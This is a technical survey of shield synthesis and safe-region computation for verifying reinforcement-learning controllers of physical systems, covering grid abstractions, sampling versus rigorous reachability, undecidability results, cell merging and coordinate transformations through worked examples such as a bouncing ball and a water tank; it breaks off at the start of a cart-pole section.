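# Learning safe regions of continuous state spaces for the verification of reinforcement-learning controllers

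## Safe regions, partitions and what verification needs from them

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. A high average reward does not guarantee safe behavior in the worst case. Verification aims to prove, relative to a model of the machine it controls, that the controller will never bring the machine into a forbidden condition.

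Many verification methods need a model with finitely many states, but the states of cars, drones and pumps are described by continuous quantities such as position, speed and pressure. Engineers usually get a finite model by dividing the continuous space into cells with a regular grid. A poor grid can make a safe system look unsafe, and a very fine one can have more cells than a computer can handle. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find the cells, or the safe region itself, automatically.

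### What the system may do now, and what it can keep up

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a hot-water tank as its example. The tank holds at most 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second and a closed valve lets in nothing, while between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the controller must keep each valve setting for at least three seconds. How the heater's energy use depends on the water level is unknown and is left to learning.

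The state of the tank is everything that affects what can happen next: the water level, the position of the valve and the time since the valve last moved. The state space is the set of all such combinations. A policy, or controller, is a rule that picks an action in each state, here opening or closing the valve. A Markov decision process (MDP) combines the states and actions with the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. The textbook MDP has finitely many states. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses a continuous version, in which a state is a point in a space of several dimensions and a probability density over next states replaces the individual probabilities.

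The safety property is the set of states in which the tank's level is above 0 and below 100 litres. Suppose that the tank holds 96 litres and the valve has just opened. The valve must stay open for three seconds, which may let in up to 6 litres, so the tank can overflow if nobody draws water. This state belongs to the safety property but lies outside the safe region, which contains only the states from which the controller can keep the tank within its limits from then on. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a rule that accounts for this difference. It forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, and when the level runs low it opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres. They make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anything abnormal has happened.

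The safe region also depends on the policy. A tank holding 50 litres is safe under a sensible policy but may overflow under one that never closes the valve. "Safe region" can therefore mean the states from which a particular trained policy keeps the system safe, or the larger set from which some choice of actions does. Control theorists call a set forward invariant if a system with a fixed policy never leaves it after starting inside, and controlled invariant if some admissible control can keep the system inside.

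Terms vary between fields, and so does the meaning of "safe". In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the states allowed now form the "constraint set", and its largest controlled invariant subset is the "viability kernel". *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) uses "safe set" for the states allowed now. It treats the search for the largest controlled invariant set as a game between the control input and the disturbance, and calls that set the "winning set" of the control input. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reserve "dangerous" for states from which the environment can force a failure whatever the agent does. The difference between the set of states allowed now and its largest controlled invariant subset usually matters in practice. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time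 Robot Navigation* (2026) describes it as typical for a moving robot, which may be clear of an obstacle but moving too fast to avoid it.

### From a continuous space to a finite model

Model checking is a verification method in which an algorithm explores every possible behaviour of a model and reports whether any of them breaks a stated property. This exhaustiveness is its advantage over simulation, which covers only the runs that somebody has tried, but an algorithm cannot visit the infinitely many points of a continuous space one at a time. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to divide the state space into finitely many non-overlapping cells (a partition) and build a finite model whose states stand for the cells (an abstraction).

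The usual partition is a rectangular grid. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name for computing safe strategies. The user defines the grid with two lists of numbers. One gives the granularity, which is the width of the cells in each dimension, and the other gives an offset that shifts the whole grid along the axes. The total number of cells is the product of the number of intervals in each dimension, so ten intervals in each of three dimensions give a thousand cells.

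The abstraction also needs transitions. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, define them as follows. Let δ(s, a) be the set of states that the system can reach in one control period from state s under action a. Then

C –a→ C′ holds exactly when some state s in C has a successor in C′, that is, when δ(s, a) ∩ C′ is not empty.

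A single state in C is enough to create the arrow, even if every other state in C goes elsewhere. The definition also drops the MDP's probabilities and keeps only the possible successors, so a one-in-a-million gust of wind counts as much as an ordinary breeze. Other methods keep the probabilities, or at least bounds on them in an interval MDP, and compute how likely a failure is. Finding the arrows can be hard, and for some nonlinear dynamics no algorithm can decide them all exactly.

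With the arrows in place, an algorithm can compute the safe cells. It starts from all cells that lie wholly inside the safety property. It then deletes any cell in which every action has at least one possible successor outside the current collection. Each deletion may strand other cells, so the algorithm repeats the check until nothing changes. In symbols, with φ for the safety property, the result is the largest set K of cells such that

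K = {C : C ⊆ φ} ∩ {C : there is an action a such that C –a→ C′ implies C′ ∈ K}.

The word "largest" is needed because the empty set also satisfies the equation. Deleting cells from the top down finds the largest solution, and the process must stop because each round removes at least one of finitely many cells. A set that such a rule leaves unchanged is called a fixpoint. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same computation as growing a set of dangerous states, and note that it takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

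The formula describes a two-player game. The controller picks an action, and an imagined opponent picks any successor cell that an arrow permits. The opponent represents all uncertainty, including wind and other traffic. On a grid, it can also choose where the system is inside the current cell, and it can choose again at every step.

### One line, three grids

Verification results can depend heavily on how the state space is divided into cells, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let the state x range over [0, 4), and let every state with x ≥ 3 be unsafe. The only action moves the system from x to x′ = x/2 + 1.2.

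The true safe region, which is easy to find by hand, is the whole safety property, [0, 3). If x is below 3, then x′ is below 2.7, so the system never leaves [0, 3). Its distance from 2.4 halves at each step. A good method should return exactly [0, 3) as the safe region. The table gives the cells and successors for three grids.

| Grid | Cell C | Where C goes in one step | Cells reached | Wholly below 3? | Outcome |
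|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1 | [0, 1) | [1.2, 1.7) | [1, 2) | yes | kept |
| | [1, 2) | [1.7, 2.2) | [1, 2), [2, 3) | yes | kept |
| | [2, 3) | [2.2, 2.7) | [2, 3) | yes | kept |
| | [3, 4) | [2.7, 3.2) | [2, 3), [3, 4) | no | excluded at the start |
| Width 2 | [0, 2) | [1.2, 2.2) | [0, 2), [2, 4) | yes | deleted in round one |
| | [2, 4) | [2.2, 3.2) | [2, 4) | no | excluded at the start |
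| Width 1, shifted by 0.5 | [0, 0.5) | [1.2, 1.45) | [0.5, 1.5) | yes | kept |
| | [0.5, 1.5) | [1.45, 1.95) | [0.5, 1.5), [1.5, 2.5) | yes | kept |
| | [1.5, 2.5) | [1.95, 2.45) | [1.5, 2.5) | yes | kept |
| | [2.5, 3.5) | [2.45, 2.95) | [1.5, 2.5), [2.5, 3.5) | no | excluded at the start |
| | [3.5, 4) | [2.95, 3.2) | [2.5, 3.5) | no | excluded at the start |

On the grid of width 1 the algorithm starts with [0, 1), [1, 2) and [2, 3). All their successors are among the same three cells, so it deletes nothing and returns [0, 3), the correct answer.

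On the grid of width 2, the algorithm starts with only [0, 2), because [2, 4) contains unsafe states. States in [0, 2) from 1.6 upward move to 2 or slightly beyond, which creates an arrow into [2, 4). There is no other action to try, so the algorithm deletes [0, 2) and no intervals remain. It therefore finds no safe starting point, even though the system is safe from every permitted one.

The shifted grid has cells of width 1, except for a half-cell at each end. The cell [2.5, 3.5) straddles the limit at 3, so the algorithm excludes it at the start and loses the harmless states from 2.5 to 3 along with the harmful ones. The remaining three cells lead only to one another, so the result is [0, 2.5). Every state in it is safe, but it is a sixth smaller than the true safe region.

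On this line, where the boundaries fall matters more than the number of cells. A partition into just [0, 3) and [3, 4) would also give the exact answer, since [0, 3) moves to [1.2, 2.7), which lies inside it, but drawing that boundary requires already knowing the safe region.

### Why the verdict "safe" carries over and "unsafe" may not

None of the three grids has a dangerous state in a safe cell, and the same is true of any grid whose arrows include everything the real system can do. If the system is in a safe cell and takes an action that the computation permits there, an arrow leads to whichever cell it reaches. The algorithm permits an action only if all its arrows lead to safe cells, so the new cell is also safe and therefore lies inside the safety property. The same argument applies at every later step, and it covers all the infinitely many states in the cell, including those that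 no one has ever simulated. However, it covers the system only at the end of each control period, unless the model also records the moments in between.

An over-approximation is a model that includes every behaviour of the real system, and possibly others. A method is sound if its "safe" verdicts are always true of the original system under the stated assumptions. Peper and colleagues list four mistakes that break soundness: covering only part of the state space, leaving out transitions, removing inconvenient behaviour from the model without proving that this is harmless, and translating the safety property so loosely that the finite model can satisfy it when the real system does not.

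The verdict "unsafe" has no such guarantee. On the grid of width 2, the finite model contains a path from [0, 2) to the unsafe part of [2, 4). This path exists because the model does not record where in a cell the system is, so a system that enters [2, 4) near 2 can then be treated as being at 3 or above. A real run from 1.9 goes to 2.15, then 2.275, and then approaches 2.4. The path is therefore a spurious counterexample, which exists in the abstraction but not in the original system. A failed verification can mean either that the system is dangerous or that the model is too crude, and one has to replay the path on the original dynamics to find out which.

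Leaving out arrows removes spurious paths, but the result is then no longer proved. Suppose an engineer tests the cell [0, 2) only at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The successors are 1.2, 1.45, 1.7 and 1.95, all inside the cell, so the algorithm now keeps it. The verdict happens to be true here, but the four samples did not establish it, because they missed every state whose successor lies outside the cell.

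### Shields, and the cost of a coarse cell

The safe-cell computation yields a safe region and a set of permitted actions for each cell. These sets define a shield, which blocks all other actions. The learning algorithm can optimise reward over the permitted actions in any way without affecting the proof of safety. An engineer can apply the shield during training, so that the agent chooses only among safe actions, or add it to a finished policy and replace unsafe choices. In a cruise-control simulation by Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, the agent trained under the shield achieved a 39% lower value of the cost function than one that received the shield after training, with safe replacements picked at random. This is probably because the second agent had learned to rely on actions that the shield then blocked.

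A shield is permissive if it blocks few actions unnecessarily. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible given its finite abstraction of the system. It blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some system that fits the abstraction. A coarse abstraction fits many systems besides the real one, so even a minimally interfering shield can block actions that are safe in the real system.

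Adding a second action to the example, one that moves the system to x/2 + 1.6, shows this. On the grid of width 1, this action takes the cell [2, 3) to [2.6, 3.1), which touches the unsafe cell, so the shield blocks the action throughout [2, 3). Only states from 2.8 upward actually reach 3. The grid finds the exact safe region, but the shield still blocks the action in the lower four-fifths of the cell, where it is harmless. This matters for a learning agent because a restrictive shield may keep it from discovering the best policy.

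The standard repair is refinement, which splits cells to make the abstraction more precise. If one splits [2, 4) at 3 in the grid of width 2, the cell [0, 2) leads only to itself and to [2, 3), so the algorithm recovers all of [0, 3). As long as the arrows are exact, splitting never shrinks the computed safe region, because whatever keeps a cell safe also keeps its pieces safe. Sliding the boundaries can shrink it, as the shifted grid showed. Refinement also makes the abstraction larger. Halving the width of every cell doubles the number of cells on a line and multiplies it by 64 in six dimensions. Peper, Gast and colleagues (2026) accordingly describe a long-standing design question in *$S^3$*: how to distribute a limited number of cells so that the model stays sound and produces few spurious transitions.

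For any method that answers this question automatically, we can ask what the machine learns, what a person still supplies, and which states the guarantee covers. With an ordinary grid, the machine learns nothing about the cells, and the person supplies a lot. A user of UPPAAL Coshy supplies the model, the safety property, the granularity and the offset, decides which variables the grid may ignore, and can set whether leaving the modelled range counts as safe.

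If the arrows include every possible transition, the guarantee covers every state in every safe cell, provided that the model is right. UPPAAL Coshy instead finds the arrows by simulating from sample points in each cell, as did the 2023 work on which it builds. The test case in that earlier work was a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion. With two sample points per dimension, one of the resulting shields let a randomly acting agent reach a forbidden state. With four points on the same grid, a million simulated episodes produced no failure, which put the probability of a safe run above 99.9999% with 99% confidence. This is strong evidence about the average run, but an unsampled state inside a "safe" cell could still lead to failure.

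## A hand-made grid and how it fails

The bouncing ball has only two continuous variables, yet finding a shield for it on an ordinary grid takes hundreds of thousands of cells. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues used this example to compare rigorous ways of building the finite model with ways that need less computation.

### The ball and its grid

The ball's state is its height p in metres and its velocity v in metres per second, which is positive when the ball rises. The ball starts at rest at a random height between 7 and 10 metres. Gravity lowers v by 9.81 metres per second every second. At each bounce, v changes sign and the ball loses a random 3% to 15% of its speed.

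Every 0.1 seconds, a player chooses whether to hit the ball. A hit has an effect only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. If the ball is falling at 4 m/s or less, the hit sets its downward speed to 4 m/s. If the ball is rising at speed v, the hit sends it down at a speed between 0.9v + 4 and v + 4. The player loses one point for each hit and so should hit as rarely as possible.

The ball counts as dead when it is within a centimetre of the ground and moves at 1 m/s or less. This is a tiny part of the state space, but the player can lose the ball long before it gets there. A ball that leaves the ground at less than about 8.9 m/s never climbs back to 4 metres, so no later action can save it. A hit can also come too late. If the player hits the ball at the top of its flight, exactly 4 metres up, it reaches the ground at about 9.7 m/s. If the bounce then removes the full 15% of its speed, the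 ball leaves at 8.3 m/s and is lost. Hitting it while it is still rising works better, because the hit reverses the upward speed and adds to it. Reinforcement learning alone did not solve the problem. An agent penalised 1,000 points for a dead ball learned an unsafe strategy that used only about 48 hits in two minutes.

Brorholt and colleagues divide the plane of heights and velocities into equal squares. A width of 0.02 gives about 900,000 cells, and a width of 0.01 gives 3.6 million. To find where a cell leads, their algorithm places an n × n grid of evenly spaced points in it. The algorithm simulates the ball from each point for 0.1 seconds and draws an arrow to every cell in which a simulation ends. For the random loss of speed at a bounce, it can use the worst case or sample the loss as another dimension. It then computes the safe cells in the usual way.

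The rigorous alternative was JuliaReach, a tool that computes a set guaranteed to contain all successors of a cell. It advances in small time steps, and larger steps shorten the computation but make the set less precise. The sampled shields were tested over a million episodes with a randomly acting agent.

| Cell width | Method for finding the arrows | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | sampling, n = 2 | 1 min 50 s | the agent reached a dead state |
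| 0.02 | sampling, n = 4 | 2 min 14 s | no failure |
| 0.02 | sampling, n = 16 | 11 min 3 s | no failure |
| 0.01 | sampling, n = 2 | 16 min 49 s | no failure |
| 0.01 | sampling, n = 4 | 19 min | no failure |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | initial state judged unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | shield safe by construction |

The failure at n = 2 disappears with either more points per cell or smaller cells. Either change quadruples the number of simulated starting points, to 14.4 million per action.

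JuliaReach solved 7.2 million problems, one for each cell and action, in 41 hours, or about 20 milliseconds per problem. The larger time step gave a false alarm, since the smaller one produced a shield on the same grid. At a width of 0.02, the tool could not show that any safe strategy exists. The ball is also an easy case for JuliaReach because its motion between bounces follows linear equations.

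For a boost converter, a circuit that raises a voltage from 10 to 15 volts, sampling with n = 2 on a grid of width 0.05 produced a shield that had no failures in its test. With n = 3 and n = 4, the algorithm found more arrows and marked the initial state unsafe. The shield therefore existed only because the coarser sampling had missed some arrows. On grids of width 0.02 and 0.01, all three values of n produced a shield.

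### What a million good runs establish

If an episode fails with probability q, a million episodes all succeed with probability (1 − q)^1,000,000, which falls below 1% once q exceeds about 4.6 in a million. A million episodes without a failure therefore give 99% confidence that an episode is safe with probability above 99.9995%, the figure Brorholt and colleagues report for their other models. The 99.9999% they report for the ball would require about 4.6 million episodes without a failure.

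Both numbers come from episodes that start at the prescribed heights and follow a random player. The researchers chose a random player because a trained one may have learned to avoid danger and would then hardly test the shield. However, a trained player is penalized for every hit, so it has a reason to wait until the last permitted moment. It may then spend more time at the edge of the safe region, where a missing arrow does the most harm.

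The same work measured how many arrows the sampling misses by drawing 100 million random states and checking whether the finite model had an arrow for the step the ball actually took. With n = 3 and cells no wider than 1, it had one in more than 99% of cases. Most missing arrows are probably harmless, since they lead to cells next to ones the algorithm did find, and neighbouring cells usually get the same verdict. A missing arrow matters if it crosses the boundary of the safe region and no other arrow reveals the danger.

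In 2023 the researchers worked out by hand, for each model, how to sample the random outcomes systematically. Brorholt and colleagues found this step difficult to automate, so UPPAAL Coshy, the 2025 tool that automates the method, draws the outcomes at random and lets the user decide how many times to repeat each simulation. It can therefore miss a rare outcome even from a starting point that it tests.

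### Why no general algorithm finds every arrow

The ball is a hybrid system, which means that it combines continuous motion with sudden jumps. Deciding where to draw the arrows is a reachability problem, because we must check whether the system can get from one cell to another within one control period. For the ball, an algorithm can do this exactly, because the question can be written as a formula about real numbers that contains only polynomials. A method by the logician Alfred Tarski decides all such formulas, although the time it needs can grow doubly exponentially. If the dynamics contain functions such as sines, the problem becomes undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer every case correctly.

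Reachability is also undecidable for some systems with much simpler motion. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) proves this for automata whose only continuous variables are clocks and a single stopwatch that can pause. The proof uses two-counter machines, minimal computers that can only increase, decrease and test two whole numbers. For any such machine, one can build an automaton that reaches a certain state exactly when the machine halts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine halts, so none can decide reachability for all these automata.

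An arrow covers only one control period, which makes the question easier for some systems. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues, 2011) gives an algorithm for a class of automata in which each condition concerns a single variable and no variable decreases as time passes. If variables may both rise and fall, the problem is undecidable even within one unit of time.

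Their construction fits unlimited computation into that unit by performing the steps at times 0, 3/4, 15/16 and so on. After i steps, a variable x = 1/4^(i + c) represents a counter with the value c. Dividing x by 4 during a step leaves the counter unchanged, dividing it by 16 adds one, and leaving x alone subtracts one. For example, if the counter is 2 after three steps, x is 1/4⁵. Dividing x by 16 in the next step gives 1/4⁷, which represents a counter of 3 after four steps.

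No real pump or ball has variables this precise, so one could object that these proofs have little relevance to engineering. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models (Full Version)* (2020) discusses this objection and points to an earlier proof that covers "robust" systems, in which every run close enough to a successful one must also succeed. The paper also shows that for hybrid systems with random delays, even approximating the probability of reaching a given state is undecidable in general.

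Many individual systems, such as the ball, are tractable, but a tool for all hybrid systems must err in one direction. JuliaReach may add arrows that don't belong and can then fail to find a shield. Sampling may miss arrows, so it can't prove that a shield is safe.

### Circular motion on a square grid

Exact arrows do not help if the cells have the wrong shape. In 2024, Brorholt and colleagues illustrated this with a harmonic oscillator, here a point that circles the origin in the square [−2, 2) × [−2, 2). The controller has no choice of action. In one control period the point turns clockwise by 1.2 radians, or about 69 degrees:

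(x, y) → (0.36x + 0.93y, −0.93x + 0.36y).

A disc-shaped obstacle is centred at the origin. Every orbit is a circle around the origin, so a point that starts outside the disc never touches it.

A grid of width 1 divides the square into 16 cells. A disc with a radius of up to 1 touches the four cells that meet at the origin, so the algorithm excludes them at the start. Together they form a square from −1 to 1 in both dimensions. The point (1, 0), in the cell [1, 2) × [0, 1), moves to (0.36, −0.93), which is inside the excluded square, so the algorithm deletes that cell. Each of the eight cells that share a side with the excluded square contains such a point, so the algorithm deletes all eight in the first round.

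Only the four corner cells remain. The upper right one contains the point (1, 1), which moves to (1.29, −0.57), in a cell that the algorithm has just deleted. The same happens in the other corners, so no cells are left after the second round. Even with an obstacle of radius 0.1, which covers 0.2% of the square, the algorithm would delete every cell.

Brorholt and colleagues remark that finer partitions could still work, because the example requires safety only at the end of each control period. But no rectangular grid, however fine, works for any state whose circle fits inside the square. One step must rotate the part of the surviving cells that lies within the largest such circle into itself. Rotation preserves area, so the rotated part must cover the original completely. The sides of the cells are horizontal and vertical, but the rotation tilts them by 69 degrees, so the two shapes can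 match only if the surviving part has no straight edge inside the circle. It must therefore be either the whole disc or nothing. The whole disc contains the obstacle, so no cells survive inside the circle.

In the one-dimensional example with x′ = x/2 + 1.2, the system halved its distance from 2.4 at every step, which made up for the imprecision of the cells. A rotation never shrinks distances, so the imaginary opponent can move the point a little further inward at each step until it hits the obstacle. A related model adds actions that push the point slightly inward or outward. A grid of 176,400 cells then yielded some safe cells, presumably because the controller could correct the drift, but a large area around the central obstacle was still unnecessarily marked as unsafe.

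Polar coordinates, which describe a point by its angle and its distance from the centre, remove the failure because the distance never changes.

In other cases, a finer grid is enough. For balancing a pole on a moving cart, a 20 × 20 grid contained no safe cells, while a 30 × 30 grid gave a usable shield. An engineer who finds no safe cells cannot tell from that result whether to refine the grid, change the coordinates or give up on the system.

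### How the number of cells grows

Refining the grid soon takes too much computation as the number of variables grows. The table shows the number of cells with 100 intervals per variable, and the number of simulations the sampling method needs with four points per dimension.

| Variables | Cells | Points per cell | Simulations per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100² = 10,000 | 4² = 16 | 160,000 |
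| 4 | 100⁴ = 100 million | 4⁴ = 256 | 25.6 billion |
| 6 | 100⁶ = 1 trillion | 4⁶ = 4,096 | 4.1 quadrillion |

At a million simulations per second, the case with six variables would take about 130 years per action. The shield would fill a terabyte at one byte per cell. A hundred intervals is also modest, since the UPPAAL Coshy model of the ball uses 1,300 for velocity and 550 for height.

The 2023 experiments already show the effect. The oil pump model, which had the most dimensions, took 5 hours and 23 minutes with 1.1 million cells and n = 4. The ball model took 19 minutes with more than three times as many cells.

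### Variables left out and bounds drawn by hand

Besides choosing a bad cell width, a user of UPPAAL Coshy can spoil a shield by leaving the wrong variables out of the grid or ending the grid in the wrong place.

Leaving out a variable is the easiest way to reduce the number of cells. When UPPAAL Coshy simulates from a cell, it gives each omitted variable its value in the model's initial state. This works for the ball's cost counter, which doesn't affect safety, and for the clock that times the player's decisions, which is always zero when the player acts. Brorholt and colleagues warn that a careless omission can change the transitions and make the shield unsound.

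This can happen with the hot-water tank, whose valve must keep each setting for three seconds. Suppose the user leaves out the time since the valve last moved, and the valve is free to move in the initial state. Every simulation then starts with a free valve. The shield may therefore let the controller open the valve at 96 litres, as if it could close again a second later, and the real tank can then overflow. More sample points would not reveal the mistake, because those simulations would also start with a free valve.

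The bounds of the grid can also distort the result. For the ball, the grid covers velocities from −13 to 13 m/s and heights from 0 to 11 metres, but a ball that falls from 11 metres reaches the ground at almost 15 m/s. UPPAAL Coshy sends every run that leaves the grid to a single outside cell, where it stays. By default, the tool then reports an error. The user can instead declare the outside cell safe or unsafe, and each choice gives a different shield.

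If the region outside the grid counts as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a fast ball, because the hit could push it past the bounds. This restriction comes from the edge of the grid, not from any risk of a dead ball. If the outside counts as safe, the shield is more permissive, but the computation leaves out everything that happens beyond the bounds. This omission is probably harmless for the ball, since a very fast ball is far from dead, but it would make the shield unsound for a system that can fail outside the grid or return from there in a bad state.

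The tool can also determine whether the region outside the grid is safe by sampling states there. For the ball, one sample was a ball that had stopped for good, yet had a height of 22 metres and a velocity of 26 m/s. Such a state may never occur in a real run, but one unsafe sample is enough for the tool to treat everything outside the grid as unsafe.

### Merging the cells afterwards

Neighbouring cells of a shield often have the same set of permitted actions. UPPAAL Coshy's CAAP algorithm ("Coarsify Axis-Aligned Partitionings") merges such cells into larger rectangles. Each state keeps the same permitted actions, but the shield takes up less memory, which matters if it has to run on a small embedded device.

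CAAP starts from a cell that it has not yet covered and tries to extend it by one step along a randomly chosen dimension. The extended rectangle has to obey three rules:

- All cells in it have the same set of permitted actions.
- It does not overlap any rectangle that the algorithm has already completed.
- It does not cut a region of the old partition in such a way that the rest is no longer a single rectangle.

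If the new rectangle mixes different action sets or overlaps a completed one, the algorithm undoes the step and stops extending in that dimension. If the rectangle cuts an old region badly, the algorithm first tries to extend it further in the same direction to take in the whole region. When the algorithm can't extend the rectangle in any dimension, it fixes the rectangle and moves on to another uncovered cell.

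The rule against bad cuts prevents the number of regions from growing. A cut that left an L-shaped remainder, for example, would require splitting that remainder into two rectangles. The rule matters when a user runs CAAP again on its own output, since on a fresh grid every old region is a single cell and no step can break the rule. Repeated runs can help because the algorithm depends on random choices and does not guarantee the smallest number of regions, but the first run brings most of the reduction.

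Brorholt and colleagues tested the tool and CAAP on four models. In one, the random walk, a player must cover a set distance before time runs out and chooses between fast and slow steps, with a higher penalty for fast ones.

| Model | Cells | Regions after merging | Time to compute the shield | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Boost converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
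| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

For the ball, CAAP replaced an average of about 480 cells with each region. Half of the original cells describe a ball that has already stopped, and the algorithm marks all of them as unsafe at once. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations for each model and saw no failure. For the ball, this limits the probability of an unsafe run to about 1 in 1,900, which is much weaker evidence than the million episodes of 2023.

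If the arrows were exact, the 2,972 regions would have been enough to compute the ball's shield. All states in a region permit the same actions, and a permitted action leads only to safe regions. Treating each region as one cell would therefore give the same safe states and permitted actions, so most of the fine cells were unnecessary for the result.

But CAAP finds the regions by comparing the permitted actions of neighbouring cells, which are known only after a shield has been computed on the fine grid. Merging therefore makes the finished shield smaller but does not reduce the computation needed to produce it. Starting with larger squares in the same coordinates makes the ball's shield less permissive or leaves no shield at all, although coordinates based on the ball's energy allow a grid with far fewer cells. For a system with six variables and a trillion cells, the computation would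 never produce a shield for CAAP to merge.

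## Cells derived from the dynamics

CAAP can merge cells only after the heavy computation on the fine grid. Avoiding that computation requires good cell boundaries from the start, and a model of the environment can help place them. Some quantities, such as energy, stay constant as a system moves, so a grid defined by those quantities has boundaries that follow the system's trajectories. A simulator's code also contains conditions that mark where the behaviour changes, such as whether a ball has reached the ground, and these can serve as boundaries too.

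### A grid in other coordinates

In 2024, Brorholt and colleagues kept the ordinary rectangular grid but placed it in a different space. A function f translates each state s into new coordinates t = f(s), and its inverse f⁻¹ translates back. Nobody has to rewrite the physical model, because the algorithm computes the successors of a point t under action a as

δ′(t, a) = f(δ(f⁻¹(t), a)).

It converts t back to the original coordinates, runs the model for one control period and converts the result to the transformed coordinates. It does the same with the whole set of points in a cell.

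For the ball, the researchers replaced the height p with the mechanical energy, E = 9.81p + v²/2 for a ball of one kilogram, and kept the velocity v. Energy is constant in free flight, so each state moves parallel to a grid line. For example, a ball with an energy of 80 that is rising at 5 m/s is at a height of 6.88 metres. After 0.1 seconds without a hit, it is at 7.33 metres and rising at 4.02 m/s, and its energy is still 80.

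The limits that matter for safety also become straight lines. The ball needs an energy of at least 39.2 to reach the hitting height of 4 metres. If it is falling and already too low to hit, it needs about 54.3, because a bounce that removes 15% of the speed removes 28% of the energy. Plotted by height and velocity, both limits are parabolas, and a grid of squares can follow them closely only if the squares are small.

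| Model | New coordinates | Cells, old and new | Computation time, old and new | Decision-tree nodes, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | energy, velocity | 520,000 → 650 | 19 min → 1.3 s | 940 → 49 |
| Satellite | angle, radius | 176,400 → 27,300 | 2 min 41 s → 10 s | 4,913 → 544 |
| Pole on a cart | angle, adjusted angular velocity | 900 → 400 | 0.51 s → 0.24 s | 99 → 32 |

The last column gives the size of each finished shield after conversion into a decision tree, a compact form in which every node compares one coordinate with a number.

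The earlier figures for the ball are not quite comparable, because the 19 minutes come from the 2023 grid of 3.6 million cells. A 2025 experiment allows a fairer comparison. Brorholt and colleagues added f and f⁻¹ to the ball's model in UPPAAL Coshy and used 25 intervals for energy and 26 for velocity, which gave 1,300 cells, counting flying and stopped balls separately. The computation took 5 seconds, and CAAP reduced the result to 79 regions. In the original coordinates, the computation took 218 seconds for 1,430,000 cells.

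The reductions also depend on what counts as an equally good shield. The researchers chose the grid sizes by eye so that the plots of the old and new shields looked similar. Neither shield in a pair is strictly more permissive than the other.

### Why energy and height do not work

If the ball's state is described by energy and height instead of energy and velocity, the computed shield marks every cell unsafe. Energy and height determine only the square of the velocity, so a ball rising at 5 m/s and one falling at 5 m/s at the same height have the same coordinates, and the computation has to allow for both.

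The imaginary opponent in the safety game can use this ambiguity at every step. When the ball has just bounced and is rising, the opponent can treat it as falling, which sends it back to the ground for another bounce. Each bounce reduces the ball's speed, and the opponent can repeat this until the ball is dead. A ball that reaches the ground at 14 m/s and loses 15% of its speed each time slows to below 1 m/s after 17 bounces, without ever climbing to 4 metres. A finer grid does not help, because even exact values of energy and height do not determine the direction of motion.

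### Polar coordinates and the satellite

The satellite is the variant of the oscillator in which the controller can also move inward or outward. Each such move changes the radius by 1%. The satellite must avoid several disc-shaped obstacles and stay within 2 units of the centre.

In polar coordinates the boundary of the central obstacle is a straight line, and the shield no longer excludes the safe states around it. The other obstacles are not centred on the origin, so their outlines remain curved. Each also has a tail of states from which the satellite cannot turn away in time, because changing the radius by 10% takes about ten steps, during which the satellite travels half a radian around the centre. The grid still needs small cells to follow these tails, which is probably why the number of cells fell by a factor of only 6.5.

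The new shield also helped the learning agent. The satellite earns a reward whenever it reaches a randomly placed destination. When the agent learned in the original coordinates, Brorholt and colleagues measured an average return of 1.12 without a shield, 0.79 with the old shield and 1.50 with the new one. The old shield reduced the agent's return by almost a third, presumably in part because it blocked safe routes near the centre. When the agent learned in polar coordinates instead, its return under the new shield was only 1.18.

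### Why the new shield is still sound

The soundness argument still holds after the change of coordinates. Suppose f(s) lies in a safe cell C and the shield permits action a there. The successor rule covers every original state that f maps into C, including s. If taking a in s can lead to s′, then f(s′) is among the computed successors, all of which lie in safe cells. The same reasoning applies at the next step.

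This argument works even if f merges several states into one point, because f⁻¹ then returns all of them. However, under the published definition, a cell C counts as initially safe if it lies inside f(φ), the image of the safety property, and such a cell can also represent unsafe states. Suppose that the state 1 is safe, the state −1 is unsafe and f(x) = |x|. Both states map to 1, which lies in f(φ), so the cell around 1 passes the test although it also represents the unsafe state −1. Requiring all of f⁻¹(C) to lie in φ fixes this. The three case studies avoid the problem because their transformations never merge states. Brorholt and colleagues recommend such transformations, but their reason is that merging makes the successors less precise.

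The theorem assumes exact successors, but the experiments found them by sampling, which could miss some, the same risk as in 2023. A rigorous tool would also have to enclose the curved shape that f⁻¹ produces when it maps a rectangle back.

### Deriving a transformation for the cart-pole

Someone who knew the physics chose f for the ball and the satellite. The researchers knew of no useful constant quantity for the pole on a cart, so they derived a transformation from a rough attempt at the shield.

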